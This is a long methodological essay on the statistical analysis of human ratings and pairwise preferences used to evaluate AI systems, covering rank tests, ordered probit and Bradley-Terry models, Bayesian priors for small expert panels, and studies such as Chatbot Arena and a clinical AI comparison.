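In 1990 Diana Kornbrot proposed the *rank difference test* as a remedy. According to RDocumentation's *rdt*, it pools all the ratings of both systems, ranks them from lowest to highest, then subtracts the ranks and runs the signed-rank procedure. Relabelling can no longer affect the result. In the worked example, the ten 3s share a rank of 5.5, the thirty 4s a rank of 25.5 and the eight 5s a rank of 44.5. The step from 3 to 4 is worth 20 ranks and the step from 4 to 5 is worth 19. That small difference puts all the 4-against-3 comparisons, including both of B's wins, above the 5-against-4 comparisons, and p rises to about 0.034. Kornbrot's test replaces the true distances between categories with distances that depend on how many ratings fell in each one. For ratings bunched into three categories, the sign test is easier to defend.

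### Lopsided differences

Urbano objects to the signed-rank test because it assumes that paired differences are symmetrical around zero when there is no real difference. This objection is unrelated to ordinal data. Urbano simulated lopsided differences with a true mean of zero. With 50 pairs, the signed-rank test reported a significant difference 11.7% of the time and the t-test 5.6%. With 500 pairs, the rates were 62.9% and 5.2%. The signed-rank test's rate rose because more data made it better at detecting the lopsidedness.

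Whether these results are errors depends on the question. Suppose that in 100 comparisons A is one point better 80 times and four points worse 20 times. The mean difference is zero, so the t-test is not significant, while the signed-rank test favours A (p ≈ 0.009). Urbano would count that as a false positive, since the means are equal. Someone who regards the ratings as ordinal has no reason to define "no difference" by the means, and could fairly reply that A usually gives the better answer. But a report that A had won would mislead a company that wants to avoid terrible answers. Both readers could get what they need from the number and size of A's wins and losses.

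Urbano's data were search-engine scores, which are often much more skewed than these ratings. The paired differences in the worked example have a skewness of only 0.23, at the low end of what Urbano found, so the assumption of symmetry is less of a concern here than the one about distances.

### Reading a published median and IQR

*Context-Aware Explanations for Spatialized Document Layouts* (Liu, North and colleagues, 2026) follows much of the advice for ordinal data. It presents CAPE, a system that uses a language model to explain maps on which similar documents appear close together. Ten participants each rated explanations of eight features of a map on several 1 to 7 items. The explanations came from CAPE, from the same language model without information about the map, and from a keyword method. The study reports medians and IQRs, Friedman tests, and signed-rank tests for pairs of methods.

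Liu and colleagues averaged each participant's eight ratings of a method, then took the median and IQR of the ten averages. The IQR therefore describes how much participants differed, without mixing in differences between the eight map features. Averaging also means that the tests use ten values per method and do not treat the 80 ratings as independent. But it assumes equal steps between rating points, even though they cite the ratings being ordinal as a reason for choosing non-parametric tests.

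Readers can learn more from the test statistics than from the medians. When participants rated how well an explanation helped them understand a document's position on the map, the smaller sum of ranks between CAPE and the plain language model was 1. Only one participant can therefore have rated CAPE lower, and by the smallest margin among those who rated the two differently. For usefulness the smaller sum was 3, so either one or two of the ten participants rated CAPE lower. A sign test would give p ≈ 0.021 for a split of nine to one but p ≈ 0.11 for eight to two. The claim about usefulness may therefore depend on the sizes of the differences as well as their direction.

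The participants also ranked the three explanations by helpfulness, without scoring them. They ranked CAPE first in 64 of 80 cases, and no participant gave it a worse average rank than the plain language model. For readers who doubt that the steps on a seven-point item are equal, these rankings are better evidence than the ratings that people found CAPE more helpful.

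## The case for modelling ratings as ordered categories

The sign test assumes no distances between ratings, but it only shows that A wins more often than it loses, not how much better A is. An *ordered probit model* estimates the size of the difference without fixing those distances in advance. This regression treats each rating as a range of *latent quality*, the evaluator's unobserved, continuous judgement. It estimates the widths of these ranges together with the difference between the systems.

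### How the ordered probit model works

Suppose an expert's impression of an answer's quality can fall anywhere on a continuous line. A five-point item makes the expert report that impression as one of five categories, so the model divides the line with four cut-offs, or *thresholds*. An impression below the lowest threshold produces a 1, one between the two lowest produces a 2, and so on up to a 5. The thresholds need not be evenly spaced.

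The line has no natural units, so by convention the model assumes that impressions of one system's answers, say B's, follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Syiem and Velloso explain how to find the thresholds from the ratings. If 10% of B's ratings are 1s, the lowest threshold is at −1.28, because 10% of the distribution lies below that point. If another 15% are 2s, the next threshold is at −0.67, because 25% lies below it. In practice, software estimates the thresholds jointly with the rest of the model.

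If A is better than B, the model moves the whole distribution of impressions up by an amount β and leaves the thresholds in place. More of A's distribution then lies above each threshold, so A gets more high ratings. Some evaluators are more generous than others, and some questions are harder to answer well, so the full model adds a term for each. The average impression of an answer is

η = β × system + evaluator term + question term,

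where "system" is 1 for A and 0 for B. The probability of each rating is

P(rating = k) = Φ(τₖ − η) − Φ(τₖ₋₁ − η),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, and τₖ is the threshold between ratings k and k + 1. For a rating of 1 the second term is 0, and for a rating of 5 the first term is 1.

In the worked example, the simplest version of the model, without terms for experts or questions, puts the threshold between 3 and 4 at about −0.40 and between 4 and 5 at about 1.64. The two lower thresholds cannot be estimated because nobody gave a 1 or a 2, but the comparison does not need them. The estimate of β is 1.06 (95% confidence interval roughly 0.3 to 1.8), so A's typical answer is about one standard deviation better than B's on the scale of the experts' impressions. If you drew one impression of each system at random, A's would be higher about 77% of the time.

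The estimate is almost three times its standard error, so the evidence for A is about as strong as in the t-test. Like the t-test, this version of the model treats the ratings as independent.

Adding a generosity term for each expert would not solve that problem. Expert 3 is only slightly more generous than the others overall, but puts A ahead by 1.25 points on average, while Experts 1 and 2 each put A ahead by 0.125. To describe this, the model also needs to let β vary from expert to expert. *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data* (Howcroft and Rieser, 2021) includes such terms for both raters and texts, because researchers want conclusions that also hold for other raters and texts.

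### When mean ratings mislead

In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) surveyed the articles that mentioned "Likert" in three psychology journals. Every article that analysed ordinal data treated it as interval data. *Ordinal Models*, a set of teaching slides, gives the number of articles as 68. Liddell and Kruschke showed that this practice can produce false alarms, missed differences and even reversals, in which the group with the higher latent mean gets the lower mean rating.

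All three errors can arise when the groups differ in spread. Take thresholds of 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, which are evenly spaced and so should suit averaging well. One system is uneven, with a latent mean of 4.4 and a standard deviation of 2.0. Another is steady, with a latent mean of 4.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The formula, with each distance from a threshold divided by the system's own standard deviation, gives these ratings:

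| | Uneven system | Steady system |
|---|---|---|
| Latent mean | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Latent standard deviation | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Ratings of 1 | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Ratings of 2 | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| Ratings of 3 | 15.5% | 8.0% |
| Ratings of 4 | 19.4% | 64.5% |
| Ratings of 5 | 48.0% | 27.4% |
| Mean rating | 3.91 | 4.19 |
| Median rating | 4 | 4 |

The uneven system has the higher latent mean but the lower mean rating because the scale stops at 5. An answer with a latent quality of 8 gets the same rating as one with a latent quality of 5, so quality above 5 doesn't raise the system's mean rating, while its bad answers still lower it.

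Changing the steady system's latent mean produces the other two errors. If both systems have a latent mean of 4.4, the steady system's mean rating is 4.38, almost half a point above the uneven system's. With enough ratings, a t-test would be significant even though the latent means are equal. If the steady system's latent mean is 3.9, its mean rating is 3.90, and the test would probably miss the half-point difference in latent means.

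This is consistent with Norman's defence of t-tests, which concerned false positives about mean ratings. The mean ratings of 3.91 and 4.38 do differ, but Liddell and Kruschke call such a result a false alarm because they want to know about the latent means.

Averaging several items would not help here. If eight items all had these thresholds and spreads, the expected averages would still be 3.91 for the uneven system and 4.19 for the steady one. Liddell and Kruschke likewise found that averaging items "does not solve or even ameliorate" the errors, which weakens Carifio and Perla's case for summed scales.

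Reversals of this kind require unequal spreads or different thresholds. When two systems have the same spread and thresholds, the one with the higher latent mean always has the higher expected rating. The standard ordered probit model assumes equal spreads, so it does little to prevent these reversals. Fitted to large, equal samples from the two systems in the table, it would also get the latent order wrong, putting the steady system ahead by about 0.1 standard deviations. To recover the true order, researchers have to let the spread differ between systems, which most software allows but does not do by default.

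Reversals also occur in real ratings. *Ordinal Models* compares the online ratings of two films. A t-test put one film ahead by 0.14 standard deviations, while an ordered probit model with unequal spreads put it behind by 0.20, and both differences were statistically significant. According to the slides, the example was cherry-picked and nobody knows how often the two methods disagree in practice.

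### Whether the latent mean is the right target

Someone choosing between the two systems in the table could reasonably prefer the steady one. About 17% of the uneven system's answers get a 1 or a 2, compared with about one in 3,000 of the steady system's. For an engineer who acts on the answers, those failures may matter far more than the uneven system's advantage of 0.2 in latent mean. That advantage also depends on differences among answers that all got a 5. If a 5 means "correct and complete", those differences may not be real.

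The opposite preference makes sense when people can easily discard the bad answers. A researcher who asks for ten ideas and keeps the best one should probably choose the uneven system. The fitted model is useful to both kinds of user because it predicts the share of answers in every category as well as the latent mean. Someone worried about bad answers can read off the probability of a 1 or a 2.

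*The sad truth about happiness scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) raises a more basic objection to comparing latent means. Bond and Lang show that when two groups' spreads differ at all, ratings alone cannot establish which group has the higher latent mean. Nobody observes the latent scale, so one can stretch or compress it, move the thresholds to match, and predict exactly the same ratings.

In the table's example, replacing every latent value x with −e^(−x/2) keeps all values in the same order but stretches the differences between bad answers and compresses those between good ones. Every rating is as probable as before, but the latent means are now about −0.18 for the uneven system and −0.13 for the steady one, so the steady system is ahead. The supposedly true order, which the mean ratings got wrong, therefore holds only on the original latent scale.

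The Happier Lives Institute, which studies well-being, replies that Bond and Lang's reversals rely on assumptions about how people report happiness that we have good reasons to reject. That may be true for happiness, but for technical answers, a scale that stretches the differences between bad answers is easy to justify, because a wrong answer can do more harm than an excellent one does good. I would therefore not treat a latent mean from an unequal-spread model as the correct value that a mean rating should match.

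Researchers can often draw useful conclusions without choosing a latent scale. Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, recommend comparing whole distributions before comparing averages. One distribution *dominates* another if it has at least as many ratings above every cut-off. In the worked example, A's ratings dominate B's.

In their invented counterexample, 100 Marines and 100 college students say how often they feel sad. The students are sadder on average, but 30 Marines and 20 students choose "always", while 40 Marines and 5 students choose "never". Neither group dominates, and a test of means or ranks would hide the most interesting part of the result, which is that more Marines choose each extreme. The uneven and steady systems have the same pattern. A random rating of the uneven system beats a random rating of the steady one 36%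 of the time and loses 37% of the time, so a rank test would find almost no difference.

Schnuerch and colleagues compare four models of the two distributions: no difference, a constant shift, dominance without a constant shift, and no consistent order. The constant-shift model is the standard ordered probit model. β is therefore a useful summary only if the data support a constant shift, which the researcher should check before reporting β.

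### Whether ordered models detect more differences

Even when the two approaches agree on which system is better, one may need fewer ratings to detect the difference. Howcroft and Rieser tested this with simulations, building on earlier work on statistical power by Card and colleagues. They fitted ordered probit models to existing ratings of generated text and used the estimates to simulate realistic ratings on a six-point scale. They then analysed each simulated study twice, once with an ordered probit model and once with a linear model that treats the ratings as interval data. Both models had terms for raters and texts.

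Each simulated study compared two systems, with 3 or 10 ratings per text and 50, 100 or 500 texts per system. The true difference between the systems ranged from a quarter of the average distance between neighbouring thresholds to the full distance. The ordered model detected the difference more often than the linear model in every setting, especially when the ratings were noisy or the difference was small. With 50 texts per system, it was about as powerful as the linear model with 100.

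Halving the number of texts would be a large saving for a study that pays experts to read long answers, but there are reasons to expect a smaller saving in practice. Howcroft and Rieser generated their ratings from an ordered probit model, so the ordered analysis had the right assumptions by construction. They ran 100 simulations per setting, so each estimate of power has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. Every setting also included a real difference, so the results do not measure either model's false-positive rate.

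That omission matters because Howcroft and Rieser corrected the linear model's p-values for the limited sample size, while the standard p-values for the ordered model have no such correction. This makes significance easier to reach with the ordered model when there are few raters, which may explain part of the gap. De Winter and Dodou compared t-tests with rank tests and found mostly small differences in power.

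The simulated studies were also larger than the studies where help is most needed. No rater saw more than 25 texts, so even the smallest study, with 100 texts and three ratings of each, required 12 people. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about studies in which three experts rate everything.

### How researchers analyse ratings in practice

Syiem and Velloso randomly sampled 100 papers that mentioned questionnaires or Likert ratings from CHI 2024, the main conference on human-computer interaction, and 94 qualified. These contained 527 tests on ordinal data, excluding regression models and tests that the papers did not specify. The 527 included 84 t-tests and 71 analyses of variance (the extension of the t-test to several groups), along with 70 Kruskal-Wallis tests, 61 signed-rank tests and 56 Friedman tests.

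By their count, 319 of the 527 tests assume interval data. Almost half of those, 154, were non-parametric tests that researchers often choose to avoid that assumption. They include the signed-rank test and the aligned rank transform, which subtracts averages from the ratings before ranking them. Only ten analyses in the sample used the family of ordered models that Syiem and Velloso recommend, which includes the ordered probit. (Another common member, the *ordered logit* model, replaces the normal distribution with a logistic one and usually gives similar results.)

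To show what ordered models can add, Syiem and Velloso reanalysed a study of training in virtual reality. The study had compared four ways of learning a task on nine workload ratings, and the original analyses of variance showed no significant differences on any of them. Using ordered probit models, Syiem and Velloso found that people who watched an avatar of themselves reported less physical demand (p = 0.019) and more stress (p = 0.037) than those who did the task.

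This is weak evidence that the original analysis missed something. Nine ratings with three comparisons each make 27 comparisons, and one or two would be expected to be significant by chance at the usual threshold. Syiem and Velloso's own rank test on physical demand found no significant difference between the two groups. The reanalysis is more useful as a demonstration of how to fit and report the model.

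### What the normal distribution assumes

The ordered probit model estimates the distances between ratings instead of assuming they are equal, but the estimates depend on its assumption that the latent variable follows a normal distribution. *Ordinal Models* gives an example in which 1,160 festivalgoers rated their mood from 1 to 6. The estimated band for a rating of 5 is 1.62 standard deviations wide, four times as wide as the band for a 3, because 57% of the respondents chose 5 and a normal distribution can fit that many people only in a wide band. A skewed latent distribution could have produced the same counts with equal bands.

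Ratings of a single system cannot show which description is right, because four thresholds can reproduce any set of five percentages exactly. Ratings of two systems provide a partial check, because one shift has to account for the differences in all five categories. The fit is rough in the worked example, where the model predicts that 5% of B's ratings and 28% of A's will be 5s, compared with 0% and 33% in the data.

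Fabian and colleagues (2024), writing about life satisfaction, argue that ordinary regression and ordered probit make closely related assumptions in most applications. If the latent variable is normal and the ratings form a bell curve, the steps between ratings must be roughly equal, so the two methods should give similar results. Their results are more likely to differ when ratings cluster at one end of the scale, as they often do when good systems answer questions.

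The model also assumes that everyone uses the same thresholds, apart from differences in generosity. Kruschke made this assumption on his blog, Doing Bayesian Data Analysis (2017), when he modelled the star ratings of 30 films. A reader objected that the assumption requires raters to be calibrated with one another, and that avoiding it takes several ratings from each person. A generosity term moves all of an expert's thresholds by the same amount, so it cannot represent an expert who gives 5s only to flawless answers and 1s only to nonsense. That expert's thresholds are further apart than other people's.

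Studies in which every expert rates every answer have several ratings per person, but seldom enough to estimate separate thresholds for each expert. *Ordinal Models* estimates separate thresholds for each of six festivals in the mood data. One festival's lowest threshold is −6.0, with an interval from −15.4 to −1.7. The worked example has only 16 ratings per expert, too few to estimate separate thresholds without strong assumptions about how much experts differ.

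### Small panels and Bayesian priors

Researchers usually fit these models by *maximum likelihood*, which chooses the values that make the observed ratings most probable. With few ratings, this may not give a finite estimate. Expert 3 gave B four 3s and four 4s, and gave A two 4s and six 5s. For these 16 ratings alone, a larger shift always fits better, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of β is infinite. *Europeans support large carnivore recovery*, a survey study, uses Bayesian models partly because maximum likelihood can have trouble reaching a solution and often gives overconfident results in small to moderate samples.

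A Bayesian fit combines the data with a *prior*, a distribution that describes which values we consider plausible before seeing the ratings. If the prior for β is a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, shifts of more than three standard deviations are unlikely. With this prior and no prior information about the thresholds, the most probable shift for Expert 3 is about 2.2. If the prior's standard deviation is 1 instead, the most probable shift is about 1.7. Both estimates are more plausible than an infinite shift, but they differ only because the priors differ.

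Priors on the thresholds help with unused categories. Syiem and Velloso describe a default prior that makes every rating equally likely before the data come in. In the worked example, such a prior would keep the thresholds for 1s and 2s in the model even though nobody gave those ratings.

The hardest quantity to estimate is how much evaluators differ from one another. Even if you knew each expert's generosity exactly, three experts would give a very imprecise estimate of the standard deviation among experts in general. If generosity is normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about half the estimate to more than six times it. With ten experts, it runs from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. The same problem affects estimates of how much experts differ in the strength of their preference for A. Maximum likelihood can estimate those differences as zero, in which case the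 model treats Expert 3's strong preference for A as noise and the interval for β is too narrow.

Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, recommends half-t priors when there are few groups. These allow only positive values and make very large ones unlikely. In a 2018 blog post, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation*, he favours a half-normal prior with a scale of 1, which puts about 95% of its probability below 2. He also describes priors that stop a single best estimate from falling to zero.

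Under the half-normal prior, experts probably differ in generosity by less than two standard deviations of a single impression on the ordered probit scale. This is a reasonable starting point and rules out the absurdly high values in the interval from three experts, but it leaves a lot of uncertainty. Even with six festivals and over a thousand responses, a Bayesian fit in *Ordinal Models* estimated the standard deviation between festivals at 0.30, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.81. A panel of three or four experts provides even less information, so a study that uses one should report how much its conclusion changes under a wider and a narrower prior.

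## The case for choosing between two answers instead of rating each

Much of the ordered probit model describes how people use a rating scale, specifically how generous each expert is and where the thresholds between ratings lie. Researchers can avoid most of this by asking for pairwise preferences, because an expert doesn't need a scale to say which of two answers is better.

The model itself shows why. An expert's average impression of A's answer is β plus the evaluator term plus the question term, and the average impression of B's answer is the same without β. A choice depends only on the difference between the two impressions, so the evaluator and question terms cancel and the thresholds drop out:

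P(expert prefers A) = Φ(β / √2).

The formula includes √2 because the standard deviation of the difference between two independent impressions is √2 times that of a single impression. In the worked example, the formula gives the 77% already estimated from the ratings.

Subtracting an expert's rating of one answer from their rating of the other also removes the effect of how generously that expert rates. But when the two ratings are equal, the difference is zero even if the expert slightly preferred one answer. This may be true of some of the 11 ties in the worked example.

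### Whether people choose more reliably than they rate

Chatbot conversations that receive the same rating can still differ in quality. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (Liang, Zou and Yu, 2020) examines 3,608 conversations between Amazon Alexa customers and a chatbot. Customers gave 44% of the conversations the top rating of 5, but an expert who read 50 of the top-rated conversations thought 27 deserved a 4 or less. The paper also cites internal Amazon studies in which users gave several conversations the same score but still had a clear order of preference among them.

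Experts then chose the conversation they preferred from each pair. When the customers' ratings differed by one point, the experts preferred the lower-rated conversation 45% of the time, so the ratings predicted their choices little better than chance. With a four-point difference, this fell to 16%. However, different customers had rated the two conversations, so some of the disagreement arose because some customers rated more generously than others. Ratings should match preferences more closely in a study where the same expert rates both answers.

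Political and social research provides similar evidence. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) cites work by Carlson and Montgomery in which scores derived from pairwise choices were more reliable than experts' direct ratings.

The most relevant recent test is *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which a language model wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. For each task, each of 51 lawyers either scored three answers against an expert-written checklist or chose between them in pairs. The lawyers preferred the answer of higher intended quality in 66.9% of their choices, while it scored higher on the checklist 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a choice and 4.7 minutes for a checklist.

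Length explains part of this. The better answers were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues generated new versions of the worse answers to reverse which was longer, and collected 300 more choices. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' preference for the better answers beyond the 50% expected by chance was associated with length. Without that part, the lawyers would have picked the better answer about 56% of the time, close to the checklist's 54%. This comparison is rough because length may have raised the checklist scores too, and a longer legal answer may be better since it covers more. The study also doesn't compare choices with Likert ratings, since a checklist awards points for specific content.

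The time saved by comparing pairs depends on the number of systems. Three answers make three pairs, so both methods needed three judgements per task. With nine answers, comparing all 36 pairs would take about 69 minutes at the lawyers' median speeds, compared with 43 for nine checklists.

### Why averaged ratings can misstate preferences

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, argue that average ratings can favor the system an evaluator likes less, even when the evaluator treats all the steps on the scale as equal. They use the economic term *utility* for how good an evaluator thinks a text is. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 5 and the evaluator reports it by rounding up to a whole number. Every answer from system X has a utility of 3.9 and gets a 4. Half of system Y's answers have a utility of 3.1 and get a 4, and the other half have a utility of 4.1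 and get a 5. X has the higher average utility (3.9 against 3.6), but Y has the higher average rating (4.5 against 4).

Rounding up adds less than a point to any answer, so this kind of reversal can only happen when two systems are within a point of each other. New systems often improve on old ones by less than a point.

The other main objection to ratings is that people use different parts of the same scale. Someone whose ratings range from 1 to 5 has more influence on the mean than someone who gives only 3s and 4s. In the worked example, A's ratings add up to 12 more points than B's, and 10 of those points come from Expert 3. We can't tell from the ratings whether Expert 3 cares more about the difference or just uses a wider range. Having experts choose between the answers would reduce Expert 3's influence only slightly, since seven of A's nine net wins also come from Expert 3.

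Ethayarajh and Jurafsky extend an earlier proof to show that averaging ratings across people is sound only if they agree on the best and worst possible outputs and give them the same scores. Translators can come close by looking at a correct and an incorrect reference translation. Researchers could do something similar for a technical question with a known answer, but not for an open design question.

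They also criticise choosing between individual answers. System X's answers might win more than half of the comparisons, but people might still prefer system Y because X occasionally fails catastrophically. No formula for combining choices can determine how much a rare failure should count, so they suggest letting the evaluator decide.

### Asking about whole systems

In the protocol they propose, *system-level probabilistic assessment*, each evaluator reads several outputs from both systems, labelled X and Y, and then estimates, from 0 to 100, the chance that X is the better writer. Researchers average these estimates and test whether the mean differs from 50%. As a check, they can also ask for the chance that Y is better and exclude anyone whose two answers add up to more than 110.

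Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested the protocol on stories by GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Ninety crowd workers read stories that four sizes of the model and people had written for five prompts. Each worker rated the stories from 1 to 5 and also compared the systems. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected each model to beat the next smaller one, and people to beat the smallest model but be indistinguishable from the largest.

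| Comparison | Estimated chance that the first is better | Difference in mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Second-smallest model against smallest | 68.8% | 0.64 |
| Second-largest against second-smallest | 63.0% | 0.32 (not significant) |
| Largest against second-largest | 57.5% | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Smallest against people | 42.0% | −0.82 |
| People against largest | 54.4% (not significant) | −0.39 |

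They conclude that the new protocol recovered all five expected results and the ratings only two. But two of the results they count as significant, the 42.0% and the −0.39, are significant only at a 10% threshold. At the usual 5%, the new protocol recovered four of the expected results and the ratings three. The ratings also put the four models in the right order, and fell short only because two of the gaps between models were not statistically significant.

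Noise in the ratings may be enough to explain why two of the gaps were not significant. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue instead that the ratings misrepresented what people preferred, because every test had a power close to 1 for the observed difference. That figure is hard to reconcile with the two nonsignificant results, because a test that only just reaches significance has a power of about 50% for the observed difference, and one that falls short has less.

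The protocol also suits small expert panels poorly. Each evaluator gives one number per pair of systems, so three experts would give only three numbers for each pair, however many answers they read. The system labels also have to stay the same throughout, so they can't be shuffled to guard against anchoring. A small study could still add the protocol's question at the end, after the experts have judged the answers one pair at a time.

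### Comparing more than two systems with the Bradley-Terry model

With two systems, a researcher can simply count wins. With more, each system may have faced different opponents, and a win against a strong one should count for more. The *Bradley-Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives each system a strength p. In the form used by Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, the probability that system i beats system j is

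P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

Suppose A beats B in 20 of 30 comparisons, B beats C in 20 of 30, and nobody has compared A with C. A must be twice as strong as B, and B twice as strong as C, so strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit the data. Only the ratios matter, so 8, 4 and 2 would fit equally well. The model then predicts that A would beat C with probability 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%.

That prediction may be wrong. If researchers then compare A with C 30 times and A wins only 18, no set of strengths fits all three results. The maximum-likelihood strengths are about 1.44 for A, 1 for B and 0.69 for C. They predict that A beats B 59% of the time and C 68% of the time, but the observed rates are 67% and 60%. A reader who sees only the strengths cannot tell that the fit is poor, so a study should also report the win rate for every pair.

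Taking logarithms shows how closely this resembles the ordered probit model. If ξ is the logarithm of a system's strength, then

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξⱼ − ξᵢ)),

so the probability depends on the distance between two systems on an unobserved scale, with a logistic distribution in place of the normal one.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used this version to rank more than 50 language models from about 240,000 votes. Visitors to a website typed any question and chose between two anonymous answers. Chiang and colleagues asked for choices because they could not hold some 90,000 people to a common standard for scores. Their standard errors remain valid in large samples even if the statistical model is wrong, but a study with a few dozen comparisons is too small to rely on this.

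As with the ordered probit model, Expert 3's ratings alone give an infinite estimate because they never favour B. Without the ties, the best-fitting ratio of strengths for all three experts together is 11 to 2, or 5.5. Extensions of the model include ties directly.

### Ranking summaries for coherence and repetition

Choices are not always more reliable than ratings. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) compared ratings with rankings on summaries of 100 news articles. Each article had four summaries by different systems and one reference summary. Some crowd workers rated each summary on a seven-point item, and others ranked the five from best to worst without ties. The study tested both methods on coherence and on repetition, which made four experiments. Each experiment used 60 workers, and three of them judged each summary.

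| | Krippendorff's alpha | Split-half reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence, ratings | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| Coherence, rankings | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Repetition, ratings | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Repetition, rankings | 0.18 | 0.91 |

*Split-half reliability* measures whether two independent runs of a study would score the systems alike. Steen and Markert repeatedly divided the judgements into halves that shared no workers or articles, then correlated the systems' scores in the two halves.

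Ranking worked better for coherence because the summaries differed noticeably in how well they held together. Most summaries had no repetition, and the majority of the ratings for repetition were 7s. A worker who rated five such summaries could give them all a 7, while a worker who ranked them had to invent an order. Some workers complained that this made the summaries hard to rank.

Ranking improved coherence judgments less than one would expect from the difference in alpha. Two workers who agree on the order of five summaries but differ in generosity will give identical rankings but different ratings, which lowers alpha for the ratings. Since every worker judged all five systems, these differences in generosity barely affected the comparison between systems, and split-half reliability rose only from 0.96 with ratings to 0.98 with rankings. Ranking coherence did take less working time to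 reach a given reliability, which may matter more to a study that pays by the hour.

For technical answers, overall quality and depth probably resemble coherence, because two competent answers usually differ on them. Dangerous errors are more like repetition. If most answers have none, asking which of two is safer will produce many arbitrary choices unless evaluators can declare a tie.

### A study of real clinical questions

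*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used graded preferences in an evaluation that few expert studies match in size. Its data set, Real-POCQi, contains 620 questions, lightly reworded to protect privacy, that physicians had put to OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, during one week in June 2026. The study compared OpenEvidence's answers with those of the general-purpose models Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google), GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) and Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic).

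A total of 149 practising US physicians made 1,156 comparisons on questions from their own specialties. For each question, they saw answers from two randomly chosen systems, in random order and identical formatting, without the systems' names. They compared the answers separately on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, choosing from "A is much better", "A is somewhat better", "about equal" and the two matching options for B. About two-thirds of the physicians saw only the text of the answers, and the main analysis uses their judgements. The rest also saw citations, which might have identified the systems.

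Each system's main result is its *win difference*, which is wins minus losses, divided by all comparisons including ties, and averaged over its three opponents. The table gives win differences for accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The last two columns also include the physicians who saw citations.

| System | Main analysis | Only "much better" counts as a win | When its answer was longer | When its answer was shorter |
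|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 24.7 (18.4 to 30.8) | 9.6 (5.4 to 13.9) | 35.9 (29.5 to 42.1) | 17.2 (9.3 to 25.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 (−9.3 to 6.3) | 2.8 (−2.1 to 7.8) | 7.1 (−1.4 to 16.0) | −20.9 (−30.8 to −10.9) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 (−9.5 to 5.3) | 0.2 (−4.9 to 5.3) | 6.1 (−1.4 to 13.6) | −25.5 (−36.0 to −15.2) |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 (−29.1 to −13.3) | −12.6 (−18.1 to −7.3) | 2.1 (−13.7 to 19.1) | −23.2 (−30.1 to −16.4) |

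OpenEvidence also came first on the other four aspects, with win differences from 26 to 39 points. Counting only strong preferences cut its lead in accuracy by more than half, so most of that lead came from answers that physicians found somewhat more accurate. Its lead in clinical utility shrank less, from 29.6 to 19.9 points.

Every system did better when its answer was the longer one. OpenEvidence led whether its answer was longer or shorter, so length alone cannot explain its first place. Length may explain GPT-5.5's last place, because GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons and won about as often as it lost in the others. The analysis cannot separate a bias towards long answers from the real advantage of including more correct information.

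Physicians took a median of about two minutes to read two answers and judge all five aspects, so they probably relied on what they already knew and rarely looked anything up. When two physicians judged the same pair, their judgments were within one step of each other about three-quarters of the time. This definition of agreement is lenient because it counts "about equal" and "somewhat better" as agreeing. The weighted kappa for accuracy, utility, sources and completeness was only 0.23 to 0.38.

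OpenEvidence's role in the study is the more serious concern. The company helped plan the data collection, supplied the questions from its own platform, emailed the survey to 12,000 physicians and paid the participants. However, none of the researchers works for OpenEvidence. They specified the analysis in advance, and the statistician who ran it did not know which system was which.

Those precautions protect the analysis, but the choice of questions may still favor OpenEvidence, because physicians may take to it the kinds of question it answers well. On questions from HealthBench, a public benchmark, its lead in accuracy fell to 14.1 points (3.3 to 25.3). Familiarity with OpenEvidence may also have increased its lead, which was 33.8 points among physicians with an account and 22.6 among those without one. Only 1.2% of the physicians who received the email completed the survey, and nobody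 knows how they differ from the rest.

A rival study reached the opposite conclusion. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that researchers at NYU Langone had 12 physicians judge answers to 100 real clinical questions and found that general-purpose models outperformed OpenEvidence. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. According to Feng and colleagues, those physicians scored each answer separately on a four-point scale, and the questions had originally been submitted to a hospital's version of ChatGPT. The two studies also used different questions, physicians and, in some cases, model versions, and in each study the winner was the kind of tool that had originally received the questions. The difference between rating answers and choosing between them may therefore not explain the disagreement.

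### What choices leave out

Pairwise choices cannot show whether either answer is good. If every rating in the worked example were one point lower, A would still have 11 wins and 2 losses. Chatbot Arena partly addresses this with a "both are bad" button next to "tie".

Choosing between two answers also discards the size of the difference, unless evaluators record how strongly they prefer one. Levtsov and Ustalov added long random strings to 5% of the outputs of some text-generation systems. Those systems fell close to the bottom of the ranking under two standard measures of error, but the Bradley-Terry ranking hardly changed, because a ruined output counts as one loss, the same as a slightly worse one. An engineer who might act on the ruined outputs would want to know about them.

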